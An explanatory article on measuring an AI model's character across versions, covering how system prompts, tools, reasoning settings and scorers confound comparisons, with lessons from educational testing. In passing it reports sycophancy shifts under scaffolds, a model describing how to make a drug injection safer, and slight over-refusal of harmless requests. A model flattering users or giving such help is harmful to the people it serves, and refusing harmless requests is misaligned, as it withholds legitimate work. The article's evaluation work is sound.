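# Comparing an AI model's character across versions when system prompts, tools and reasoning modes change

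## What a character probe measures and what changes around it

A character probe is a repeatable test of how warm, frank, deferential or cautious an AI model's answers tend to be. It consists of a fixed prompt, questionnaire or scenario and a rule for scoring the reply. Developers and outside researchers run such probes on the language models behind chat products like Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, often to check whether a new version has the same manner as the one it replaces.

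Comparing versions is difficult because nobody tests a model on its own. A model is a set of trained weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text, and a new version is a new set of weights. People and tests always reach the weights through an interface, which consists of the standing instructions, available tools, reasoning setting, input format, filters and request routing. New versions often come with a new interface, and a changed score can then come from the weights, the interface or the interaction between them.

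### One prompt, from the test to the weights and back

In a hypothetical probe for frankness, the tester gives the model a one-page story whose heroine is called Anna in the first paragraph and Hannah in the last, and adds, "I'm sending this to a magazine tonight and I'm so proud of it. What do you think?" The tester sends this prompt 1,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The score is the percentage of replies that point out the name change.

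Even this small test needs some justification before its score can be treated as a measure of frankness. A model could score low because it spares the writer's feelings or because it misses the slip, so a careful tester also asks, in a separate conversation, whether any name changes in the story. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) argues that a score is meaningful only when evidence supports a particular interpretation of it. Lin cites an experiment in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences.

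The prompt first passes through the harness, the software that runs the model in a test or product, passes messages and executes tool calls. The harness can greatly affect results even when answers are plainly right or wrong. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the harnesses differed.

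The system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before the conversation, from the developer or the operator of a product. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, publishes some of its own. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) contains three versions, dated July 24, October 30 and November 9, 2026. All three include instructions to use a warm tone and be willing to push back. The October version adds rules for plain writing and a rule against quoting users' words back to them unless they ask. If the story probe counted a reply as frank only when it quoted the faulty sentence, the model's score could fall between July and October even though its name stayed the same.

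A product may also put descriptions of callable tools, such as web search, into the model's context. This is tool exposure, and it adds text for the model to process whether or not the model uses any tool. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Claude's own account of instruction blocks that follow the published prompt and vary with the features in use. A model's description of its own context is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's *System prompts*, which states that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used for some chats with web search off, and that other chats use unpublished versions.

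The input format can also affect the score. If the tester uploads the story as a photograph, the model has to read both names from the image before it can notice that they differ, so a lower score may reflect poor reading.

Reasoning mode lets the model write intermediate reasoning before it answers, and reasoning effort is how much it writes. A model that works through the story line by line has more chances to catch "Hannah". The same setting name can mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) switched reasoning on in five models at settings meant to be light. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per call, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

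Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the probabilities the weights produce. The best known setting is temperature, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Outputs still vary at zero, partly because of how a provider groups requests into batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union). According to the guide, two providers can also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision.

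Filters and routing can change which model responds. The Opus 5 system prompt describes a safeguard that sends some requests for Claude Fable, a more capable model, to Opus 5, so a tester who selects Fable may be measuring Opus 5's character. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said this rerouting happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

The last part is the scorer, which may be a person, a keyword rule or a second language model acting as judge. A rule that detects criticism by searching for "Hannah" would also count "Hannah is a wonderful heroine." In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) rescored replies with a keyword rule for refusals instead of a model judge, and found that the switch would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

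### Why a release changes several layers at once

Developers tune default settings to a model's weights and release new features with them, so these layers tend to change together. A tester who edits only the model's name in the code may therefore change other things as well. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request that omits the reasoning setting runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with reasoning on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 also writes longer replies by default, and its effort levels correspond to different numbers of tokens than those of Opus 4.7, so "high" is not the same setting on both models.

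Such changes may not trigger a warning. Default effort is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* notes that a request that omits the setting still succeeds. The difference appears only in cost, speed and results.

Setting the old value by hand solves part of the problem. On Opus 5, a tester can still turn reasoning off if effort is no higher than "high". On Fable 5.2, released on November 9 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), trying to turn reasoning off returns an error because the model cannot run without it. Fable 5.2 also rejects forced tool calls and prefilled answers, in which the tester writes the opening words of the reply, so an old probe that began every answer with "My honest opinion is" cannot be reproduced exactly. Madur had a similar problem with Gemini 3.1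 Pro, which requires at least low reasoning, and used Gemini 3 Flash instead, though its "minimal" setting does not turn reasoning off completely.

Even a setting that is carried over unchanged may work differently on the new weights, so a system prompt instruction that helped one version can hinder the next. Anthropic advises programmers moving to Opus 5 to delete old instructions that tell the model to double-check its work, because it already does so unprompted and the instruction makes it check too much.

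### Splitting a score into its parts

Statisticians keep these influences apart by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + interface effect + interaction + noise

Y(m, i, r) = μ + α(m) + β(i) + γ(m, i) + ε(m, i, r)

Here m is the model, i the interface and r the individual run. The overall mean μ is the average over every combination in the test. The model effect α(m) is the difference between model m's average over the interfaces and μ, and the interface effect β(i) is the difference between interface i's average over the models and μ. The interaction γ(m, i) is what a particular pairing of model and interface adds beyond those terms, and ε is variation from run to run. The interaction reflects how much the difference between two models depends on the interface used to test them.

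The numbers in this table are invented. They give the percentage of replies to the story probe that point out the slip.

| Invented scores | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 60 |
| New model | 80 | 50 |

Whether the new model is franker than the old one depends on the interface. The new model scores 80 to the old model's 70 in the old interface, but 50 to the old model's 60 in the new interface. The easiest comparison, between the old model in its old interface and the new model in its new one, shows a 20-point drop that could be misread as the effect of the model alone. Each model averages 65 across the two interfaces, so the model effect is zero. The old interface averages 75 and the new one 55, which gives interface effects of +10 and −10. Subtracting the overall average of 65 and these effects from the scores leaves −5 for each model in its own interface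 and +5 for each model in the other's. Researchers often report the interaction as a difference between differences, here (50 − 60) − (80 − 70) = −20.

The 70 and the 50 alone don't reveal any of this, because the same two numbers would have resulted if the new model were 20 points less frank everywhere and the interface had no effect.

A crossed design removes the ambiguity by running every model version under every interface setting in the comparison. The number of cells grows quickly: two versions, two system prompts, reasoning on or off and tools present or absent make 16. A tester who treats the interface as one bundle needs only four cells, but can learn only whether the bundle matters, not which layer is responsible. Comparing scores across cells also assumes that a point on the probe means the same thing in each one, which psychometricians call measurement invariance.

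Gringras used a crossed design to test six models on four benchmarks in four configurations, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The configurations were a direct call and three scaffolds, which are harnesses that wrap the model in a larger procedure. One scaffold, map-reduce, divides a question among several calls and combines the results. On identical items for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse under map-reduce than in a direct call, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The two models' shifts therefore differ by 35.6 points, but averaging hid this reversal, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes across the whole experiment. Part of the shift may have occurred because map-reduce dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, which changed the question.

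Opus and Llama come from different companies, and successive versions of one model might differ less. But Batzner and colleagues report opposite effects within one model family, although on accuracy rather than character. Switching harnesses on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard substantially raised accuracy for one of two Claude Opus versions, 4.1 and 4.5, and lowered it for the other.

An analysis can also miss an interaction that is in the data. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the variation in scores between the model and the reasoning setting and leaves any interaction in the residual, the unexplained part. Applied to the invented table, that method would find an interface effect and no model effect, and the reversal between the models would look like noise.

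True noise shrinks as testers add runs. At 1,000 runs per cell, the standard error is about 2 points for a difference between two cells in the invented table and about 3 points for the interaction. At 100 runs, these rise to 6 to 7 points and 9 points, so a 10-point difference is hard to distinguish from noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation across items, wordings and runs, which falls as testers sample more of each, from the influence of fixed choices such as the temperature or the scoring method, which remains until testers vary those choices. Running the Anna prompt a thousand times therefore gives a very precise result for that prompt, but it doesn't reduce the error from the other sources.

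### Two questions about a new version

People who ask whether a model's character has changed may want to know whether the weights behave differently under the same conditions, or whether users now meet a different character. In the invented table, the effect of changing the weights is +10 in the old interface and −10 in the new one, while the total change for users is −20. A user who complains that the new assistant flatters more and a researcher who finds the new model franker under the old system prompt are both right.

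For the first question, testers often use the bare condition, calling the model through its programming interface (API) with no system prompt and no tools. This is easy to repeat and avoids drift from changes to app system prompts, which Anthropic states do not apply to the API. The API still applies default reasoning, sampling settings and filters, so the same bare request can run at medium reasoning effort on one version and high on the next.

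Answering the second question requires testing under the product condition, which means the settings that users of a named product receive. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct these settings fully from public documents, so they may have to test through the product itself on a known date.

Tests of a model alone and tests of a product built on it cannot replace each other. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the first cannot replace the second, based on an experiment that gave three models four different system prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 changed significantly on all three behaviors studied, while the effects for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout were either not significant or impossible to compute. The evidence is thin, with 12 under-specified prompts per cell, and finding a significant result for one model and a null result for another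 does not test whether system prompts affect the models differently. A product test, in turn, cannot show whether the weights have changed, which a developer needs to know when choosing between editing a system prompt and retraining a model, even if most users do not.

### The record of test conditions

A later tester needs a record of the original test to rebuild a cell of the table. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to note the model version, provider, code version, inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration, to state whether safeguards were on, and to keep full logs. Its guide mostly covers tests of ability and leaves out propensity tests, which include character probes. A minimal record for a probe therefore needs a few more entries, mainly about the product.

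| Layer | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Probe | Exact wording, any earlier turns, number of prompts and runs, dates |
| Model | Full version name, provider, and the model that actually answered |
| System prompt | Full text and date, or a note that it was absent or unpublished |
| Tools | Full descriptions, permission to call them, and any calls made |
| Reasoning | On, off or impossible to turn off; effort level; tokens used |
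| Input | Text or image, with file type and resolution |
| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings, or a note that the model rejects them; output limit |
| Harness | Name and code version |
| Filters | Status, refusals, retries, and switches to another model |
| Scorer | Exact rule, or the judge model's version and prompt; agreement with human scores on a sample |
| Replies | Complete raw text |

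The last entry is the easiest to neglect. A tester who has saved the old replies can apply a new scorer to both versions, even after the developer has withdrawn the old model.

Most published results fall short of this. Batzner and colleagues gathered scores for 22,235 models in 31 reporting formats. With each format weighted equally, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that served the model. Across all entries, 98% omitted the platform or marked it unknown. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. For many older scores, nobody can now fill in the missing details unless someone ran a bridge study, which compares the old and new procedures side by side, while both were still available.

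## How testing and survey research compares results after a test has changed

Educational testers and pollsters compared results across changed procedures long before anyone tested a language model. Much of their caution about these comparisons comes from one set of reading scores that nobody could explain.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a recurring US government test of a national sample of schoolchildren. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) reported in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that reading scores fell substantially between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. The two-year fall was far larger than any change NAEP had recorded since 1971, according to Mazzeo and von Davier in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*.

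NAEP's officials didn't believe the drop in reading scores. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that scores in the other subjects looked normal, and that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline in reading on their own tests. The officials even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, had affected scores. Beaton and colleagues ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in the test's procedure, but they couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

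NAEP had reused passages and questions from 1984, but it had changed much of what surrounded them. Mazzeo and von Davier list the differences.

| Feature | 1984 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping of questions | Original clusters | Same questions in new clusters and positions |
| Other subjects in the booklet | Writing | Mathematics and science, plus computer competence, history and literature at age 17 |
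| Time per cluster | Shorter | One to two minutes longer, with more questions |
| Marking an answer | Circle the option | Fill in an oval |
| Print | Original ink color and line length | New ink color and line length |

An outside panel added that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the previous one and asked more background questions. The panel blamed the apparent decline on the test's design and administration, and suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that one member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. Chall thought the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have harmed weaker readers. The majority replied that curricula do not change that fast. Both sides had to argue from what seemed plausible, because the students and the test procedure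 had changed at the same time.

In 1988 NAEP ran a bridge study to separate the effect of changing the test from real changes in students' reading. At each age it drew two randomly equivalent samples of students, gave one the 1984 materials and procedures, and gave the other those of 1986. Because the samples were equivalent, the difference between their average scores estimated the effect of the changed materials and procedures. This effect ranged from 2 to 8 points on NAEP's scale, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. At ages 13 and 17 it was 0.16 and 0.22 standard deviations, larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

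After taking procedure into account, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined slightly rather than steeply at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. They conceded that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again withheld the 1986 scores, according to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, wrote that the apparent drop had resulted "in part" from the changed order and context of the questions.

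The effect of procedure seems to have differed across age groups in direction as well as size. The original scores of 13-year-olds rose slightly, but the later analysis showed a slight decline at that age too. This implies that the new booklets raised 13-year-olds' scores and lowered those of the other two groups. If so, one correction for all ages would have made the results for 13-year-olds less accurate. Similarly, a correction measured on one language model may not suit the next.

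The bridge study compared two whole bundles of procedures, so it could not show whether the clusters, the timing or the ovals caused the difference. It also measured the effect in 1988, and applying the result to 1986 assumes that students two years earlier would have reacted the same way. Zwick and colleagues summed up the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP has since treated every change as one that might matter, so it repeats clusters of questions intact and runs a bridge study when it has to change the design.

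### Measurement invariance

A bridge study estimates how far a change of procedure moves the average. Measurement invariance is a stricter condition, because it concerns how each score relates to the trait. The usual starting point is a simple model of one test item:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

X = τ + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, for example frankness. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, the intercept τ is the expected score when the trait is zero, and ε is everything else that moves the answer. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use this model along with a formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

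F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. The equation requires that, among test takers with the same level of the trait, knowing their group gives no further information about their scores.

Researchers often test weaker versions of this requirement. Equal loadings, which psychometricians call metric invariance, allow them to compare score differences across conditions. If two test takers score ten points apart under one condition and five points apart under another, the gap in the trait is twice as large under the first. Comparing averages between conditions also requires equal intercepts.

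Suppose a frankness probe gives a score of 20 + 10 × frankness under an old system prompt. A new prompt forbids quoting, and because the scorer looks for quotations, the score drops to 10 + 10 × frankness. An old model with a frankness of 5 then scores 70 under the old prompt and 60 under the new one, while a new model with a frankness of 6 scores 80 and 70. A tester who uses the same prompt for both models, whether old or new, finds the correct gap of 10 points. A tester who compares the old model under the old prompt with the new model under the new prompt gets 70 both times and misses the improvement.

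If the new prompt also weakens the loading, so that the probe yields 10 + 5 × frankness, the two models score 35 and 40. The gap has halved although neither model's frankness has changed. In a crossed design, this would appear as an interaction. A weaker loading can shrink a gap but cannot reverse it as long as the loading stays positive. If two models swap places when the interface changes, the tester therefore needs another explanation, such as the prompt having changed the trait itself.

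A single item can also work differently between groups when the rest of the test does not, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. For instance, if a new safety filter interrupted replies to the one story about a drug overdose in a ten-story frankness probe, the new version's average would drop because of that story alone. Analysts deal with this by comparing items one at a time among test takers who are otherwise at the same level. The National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005) gives examples of reading items for 9-year-olds that worked differently in 1996 and 1999. The analysts fitted a separate curve to such items for each year, treating them as different questions. The OECD's *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?* describes a similar check of each item across countries and languages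 in PISA, an international school test.

Pollsters have measured similar shifts in attitudes, which are closer to character than reading ability is. In 2014 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, randomly assigned members of its survey panel to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or on the web. Its report, *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), gives an average difference between the two modes of 5.5 percentage points and a maximum of 18. On the telephone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. This is probably because people present themselves more favorably to a live interviewer than to a screen.

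Some of Pew's questions showed no difference, so subtracting 5.5 points from every telephone result would have corrected some comparisons but distorted others. The experiment also could not establish which answers were accurate, since people may flatter their families on the telephone or complain more in private. Random assignment measures how much the results of two procedures differ, but choosing between them takes other evidence. Similarly, a tester who finds that a model is warmer in a chat product than in the bare condition needs other evidence to decide which result better represents its character.

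### Anchor items and linear linking

NAEP could compare its procedures directly by drawing two equivalent samples from one population. Testers often can't do this, because this year's pupils are different children from last year's and take a different test. Instead they rely on anchor items, which are questions that appear unchanged in both tests. If this year's pupils do better on the anchors, testers infer that the pupils are more able, and they attribute the rest of any change in scores to the difficulty of the new test.

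Converting scores from one test to the scale of another is called linking. Linear linking matches scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from their averages:

y = M(Y) + [S(Y) / S(X)] × (x − M(X))

Here x is a score on test X, y is the matching score on test Y, M is a mean and S is a standard deviation. The formula works directly when the same group takes both tests, or when two equivalent groups take one each. When the groups differ, testers can apply it twice, first using this year's results to convert new test scores to anchor scores, then using last year's results to convert anchor scores to old test scores. The following numbers are invented.

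| Group | Full test: mean (SD) | Anchor items: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's pupils, old test | 60 (10) | 12 (2) |
| This year's pupils, new test | 50 (8) | 13 (2) |

A score of 58 on the new test matches an anchor score of 13 + (2/8) × (58 − 50) = 15, which matches 60 + (10/2) × (15 − 12) = 75 on the old test. This year's average score of 50 on the new test matches 13 on the anchors and 65 on the old test. The raw average fell by ten points because the new test was harder, but the pupils improved by five points on the old scale.

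All of this assumes that a given score on the anchors reflects the same ability in both years. Suppose this year's pupils were no better than last year's, and the anchor average rose from 12 to 13 only because the printer moved those questions to the front of the booklet, where children are less tired. The correct figure for the average pupil would be 60, but the formula would still give 65, a false improvement. A false shift of d points on the anchors produces an error of d × S(old test) / S(anchors). Here that ratio is 5, so the one-point shift produces a five-point error. Testing more pupils does not reduce it.

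Florida's third-grade reading test probably went wrong in this way. The share of pupils rated proficient rose from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, then fell to 69% in 2007. *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3* (Geisinger, Foley and colleagues, 2007) examined the anchors, which came in sets of about seven questions on one reading passage. The anchors appeared an average of 19.4 places earlier in 2006 than in their previous use, compared with 4.6 places in 2007. More children tended to answer a question correctly the further forward it had moved (correlation −0.58). The equating therefore attributed higher scores on the anchors to the children's ability, when they came at least partly from the layout.

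This evidence is weaker than NAEP's, because nobody gave equivalent groups of children the old and new layouts. Geisinger and colleagues called the placement of the anchors by far the most likely cause but allowed for some real growth, and they noted that scores in other grades had jumped by 8 points or more. They also advised against rescoring the 2006 tests, because there was no suitable formula to correct for the anchors' new positions. Decades earlier, in *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test* (1982), Dorans and Kingston had recommended the simple precaution of keeping anchors in the same position in old and new forms wherever context affects the answers.

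Testers have no firm rule for how many anchors are enough. PISA's reading trend after 2000 rested on 28 of the original 141 questions, about a fifth, whereas NAEP's 2005 and 2007 reading tests shared 77% of their clusters. Mazzeo and von Davier recommended more anchors for PISA, though they knew of no compelling research on how many are needed for a given level of stability. Even a large set of anchors fails if the context around the whole set changes. NAEP therefore prefers to link through equivalent samples of students when it can. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that the assessment treats estimates of a question's difficulty as specific to the context in which students saw it.

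The same arithmetic can link an AI test that has become too easy for models to a harder successor. For a character probe, a tester might keep twenty old scenarios in each new edition as anchors. An added risk with models is that a published scenario can end up in the next version's training data. That version may then answer the anchors well but behave no better elsewhere, which would produce the Florida error from a different cause. Keeping some anchors unpublished reduces the risk, though testing through a provider's API still sends them to the provider.

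### Human questionnaires given to language models

These methods were developed for people, and researchers have given language models many of the same instruments, including intelligence tests, personality inventories and scales for narcissism. Sühr and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat the results as measurements of the human trait unless someone has validated the instrument again for models. To make a personality test, researchers write items for a defined population, collect answers, estimate how strongly each item reflects each trait, discard poor items and repeat. The finished scoring rule depends on how answers vary together in that population, but it will produce a score for a model even if the model's answers vary together differently.

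Averages are especially easy to misread. Many inventories contain reversed items, so agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I tend to be quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to both on a five-point scale gets 4 for the first and, after reversal, 2 for the second, for an average of 3. In one human reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, average trait scores ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's average looks ordinary for a person even though its answers contradict each other. Their earlier research found this tendency to repeat one answer in models trained to follow instructions, and also found that models' answers to personality inventories did not vary together as people's do.

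Another test of a questionnaire is whether its scores predict behavior. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who compared models' rankings on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their rankings on related tasks, and concluded that the questionnaires did not transfer to models. Failing to predict behavior is a more serious problem than a strange pattern of answers, because someone choosing between two versions wants to know what each will do. A questionnaire that doesn't predict that has little use, even if its scores are perfectly repeatable.

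None of this proves that models lack stable tendencies. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a model has no personality, and that researchers can only check whether a human theory of personality explains its answers. Their criticism applies less to a probe that counts a behavior directly. For example, researchers can measure how often a model points out a changed name in a story without using human norms, although calling this "frankness" still assumes that the behavior carries over to business plans and medical questions.

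Invariance can fail between two models as well as between models and people. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's simple average much more than extra training on chemistry, but it would be odd to call that increase greater general intelligence. Similarly, a developer could raise a new version's score on the story probe by training it on conversations about proofreading, and the version might still praise a hopeless business plan.

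### Can repeated runs stand in for a population?

A single model also presents a statistical problem. In the item model above, the loading equals the covariance of score and trait divided by the variance of the trait:

λ = Cov(X, ξ) / Var(ξ)

Psychologists estimate loadings from many people, who differ in how extraverted or anxious they are. If a test has only one subject and the subject's trait is fixed, the trait's variance, Var(ξ), is zero and the loading is undefined. A thousand answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from a thousand people.

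Researchers can use the variation between repeated runs of a model to estimate the size of the error term and the test's reliability. Repeated runs may also show which answers rise and fall together. But a pattern across runs of one model need not match the pattern across models. Within one model, longer replies may point out more mistakes because they have more room, while across models, the one that writes the longest replies may also be the most flattering.

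Testing many models is more like testing many people, because the models can differ in the trait itself. But Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard were built on very few pretrained models. Treating such closely related models as independent subjects makes estimates look more precise than they are. Some researchers create more variation by telling one model to play different people, but this may reveal the model's ideas about how shy or rude people talk rather than its own default manner.

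Repeated runs and many models therefore fill part of the gap, and the question determines how much of it must be filled. A researcher needs subjects that vary in warmth to claim that ten items measure one trait called warmth, but a tester can find out whether a new harness lowers one model's score by running that model enough times in the old and new harnesses.

Models are better subjects for that narrower job than schoolchildren. A child who has taken the 1984 booklet may remember its questions when taking the 1986 booklet, so NAEP had to use two samples. A model can take both editions in fresh conversations with no memory of the first, provided the tester switches off any memory feature and can still run the old weights. A bridge study on models can therefore measure a new procedure's effect on each version separately, whereas NAEP could measure it only for groups.

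NAEP could attribute the effect of the booklets to measurement, because nobody supposes that new ink changes how well a child can read. Models are harder to test in this respect, because a new system prompt can change how warm the model actually is with users. In the item model, the prompt may change the trait ξ as well as the intercept τ. One score cannot separate the two, but several different probes can help. If a new prompt makes a model blunter about stories, business plans and computer code, under more than one scoring rule, the tendency itself has probably changed. If the change appears only under the scorer that counts quotations, the measurement is more likely the cause.

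### Tests built for models

Sühr and colleagues propose building tests for models from scratch. Researchers would look for the dimensions on which models actually differ, some of which may have no human counterpart, and drop human traits such as anxiety if they prove meaningless for models. They would state what counts as a subject (a set of weights, a model with a persona, or a distribution of answers) and what population it represents. They would also make predictions that could fail, such as that a model's frankness score from stories will predict how often it corrects a false claim in a business plan. Finally, they would run experiments that psychologists cannot, changing the order of the answers or the training data and observing the effect on an otherwise identical subject.

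Sühr and colleagues list the open problems in this program of work. The most awkward is how quickly models are replaced. A human personality test can stay in use for years because the adult population changes slowly, but few of the models sampled one year may still be in use the next. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the field may need methods that stay valid without a fixed population.

They also present an opposing view from Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, who credits benchmarks with driving progress by ranking models. Ranking requires less of a test than measurement does, and many studies have found that models keep the same order when researchers rebuild a test, even though their scores change. On this view, a tester could stop describing traits and report only which version does better on a fixed set of tasks. Sühr and colleagues answer that rankings are stable only among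 models trained on the same data, which successive versions of a commercial model seldom are. The reversals that Gringras found between scaffolds are another reason to be cautious about relying on rankings.

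## Experiments that change the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest part of the interface to change on its own, but a crossed design is complete only if both model versions receive the same prompt.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with and without a product prompt

Developers often publish a system card with a new model to report their own tests of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives many results for both the bare condition and claude.ai, the company's chat product, with its system prompt in place. The claude.ai tests are close to the product condition but don't fully match it, because they leave out the real-time safeguards that users also encounter.

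The broadest of these tests measures caution by sending single harmful requests, in seven languages and across 16 policy areas, and counting the replies that do not help with the harm.

| Harmless replies (%) | Bare | claude.ai | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 ± 0.73 | 99.53 ± 0.08 | 4.86 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 ± 0.16 | 98.54 ± 0.14 | 2.20 |
| Fable 5.1 minus Opus 5 | −1.67 | +0.99 | 2.66 |

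Fable 5.1, the newer model, scores 1.67 points below Opus 5 in the bare condition and 0.99 points above it on claude.ai. The interaction is 0.99 − (−1.67) = 2.66 points, which is also the difference between the two models' gains.

A smaller test in the same card makes it possible to check what the plus-minus figures mean. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.67% of 300 harmful prompts about elections, which is all but one of them, and the figure beside that score is ±0.66. The standard error of 299 successes in 300 is about 0.33 points. The printed figure is twice that, so it marks a 95% confidence interval. The margin of the interaction then follows from the four margins in the table:

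√(0.73² + 0.16² + 0.08² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.76

The interaction therefore lies between about 1.9 and 3.4 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation treats the four scores as independent, but they probably share most of their questions, which would make the true margin of error somewhat smaller. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Fable 5.1's bare score. Fable 5.1 also always reasons before answering, while Anthropic pools runs with and without reasoning for models that offer both, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable.

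Some interactions exist only on a particular scale. Suppose a prompt halves the failure rates of two models, from 8% to 4% for one and from 4% to 2% for the other. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2, which is an interaction when measured in points. Measured as a ratio, there is no interaction, because the first model still fails twice as often as the second. A reversal of order is an interaction on any scale where a higher percentage remains a higher score. Fable 5.1 scores below Opus 5 in the bare condition and above it on claude.ai, so the gap between them is negative in one condition and positive in the other on every such scale.

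Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall in the bare condition came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded this test strictly, counting such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use. The reversal may therefore reflect one habit in a few policy areas, which a few lines of prompt can curb, and may not extend to caution in general. The claude.ai prompt also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, from 0% to 0.34% for Fable 5.1 and from 0.09% to 0.47% for Opus 5.

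The effects were larger but much less certain in longer conversations. In the self-harm test, another Claude model plays a user over several turns, and a conversation passes only if the tested model responds appropriately throughout.

| Self-harm conversations passed (%) | Bare | claude.ai | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60 ± 14 | 94 ± 7 | 34 ± 16 |
| Opus 5 | 69 ± 9 | 90 ± 9 | 21 ± 13 |
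| Fable 5.1 minus Opus 5 | −9 ± 17 | +4 ± 11 | 13 ± 20 |

The prompt clearly helped both models. The order of the models reverses here too, but neither the gaps between them nor the interaction can be distinguished from zero. Fable 5.1's margins of error are consistent with about 50 conversations per cell, and a reliable test of a 13-point interaction would need roughly five times as many. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one earlier model, scored 58% and 54% in the bare condition, so a gap of a few points can appear without a change in the weights.

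Other behaviors hardly responded to the prompt. In multi-turn conversations about elections, Fable 5.1 scored 90% in the bare condition and 88% on claude.ai, and Opus 5 scored 91% in both. For political even-handedness, the prompt narrowed the gap between models. This test sends paired requests from opposing political sides and checks whether the model treats them alike. In the bare condition, Fable 5.1's weights scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. On claude.ai, where the prompt asks for even-handedness, Fable 5.1 was about level with other recent Claude models. Testing only on claude.ai would have missed the improvement in the weights, because the prompt had already brought the older models up to a similar level.

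### The two missing cells

The system prompt in the claude.ai column varies by model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a near-final version of that model's own prompt. Opus 5's scores are identical to those in its July system card, so Anthropic seems to have carried them over from tests with Opus 5's launch prompt. A fully crossed design would need two more cells, one for each model with the other's prompt.

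| Harmless replies (%) | No prompt | Opus 5's July prompt | Fable 5.1's September prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | missing |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | missing | 99.53 |

The interaction of 2.66 points is therefore the difference between what each model gains from its own prompt. The two models may react differently to the same instructions, or the September prompt may contain better ones. The published scores fit both explanations.

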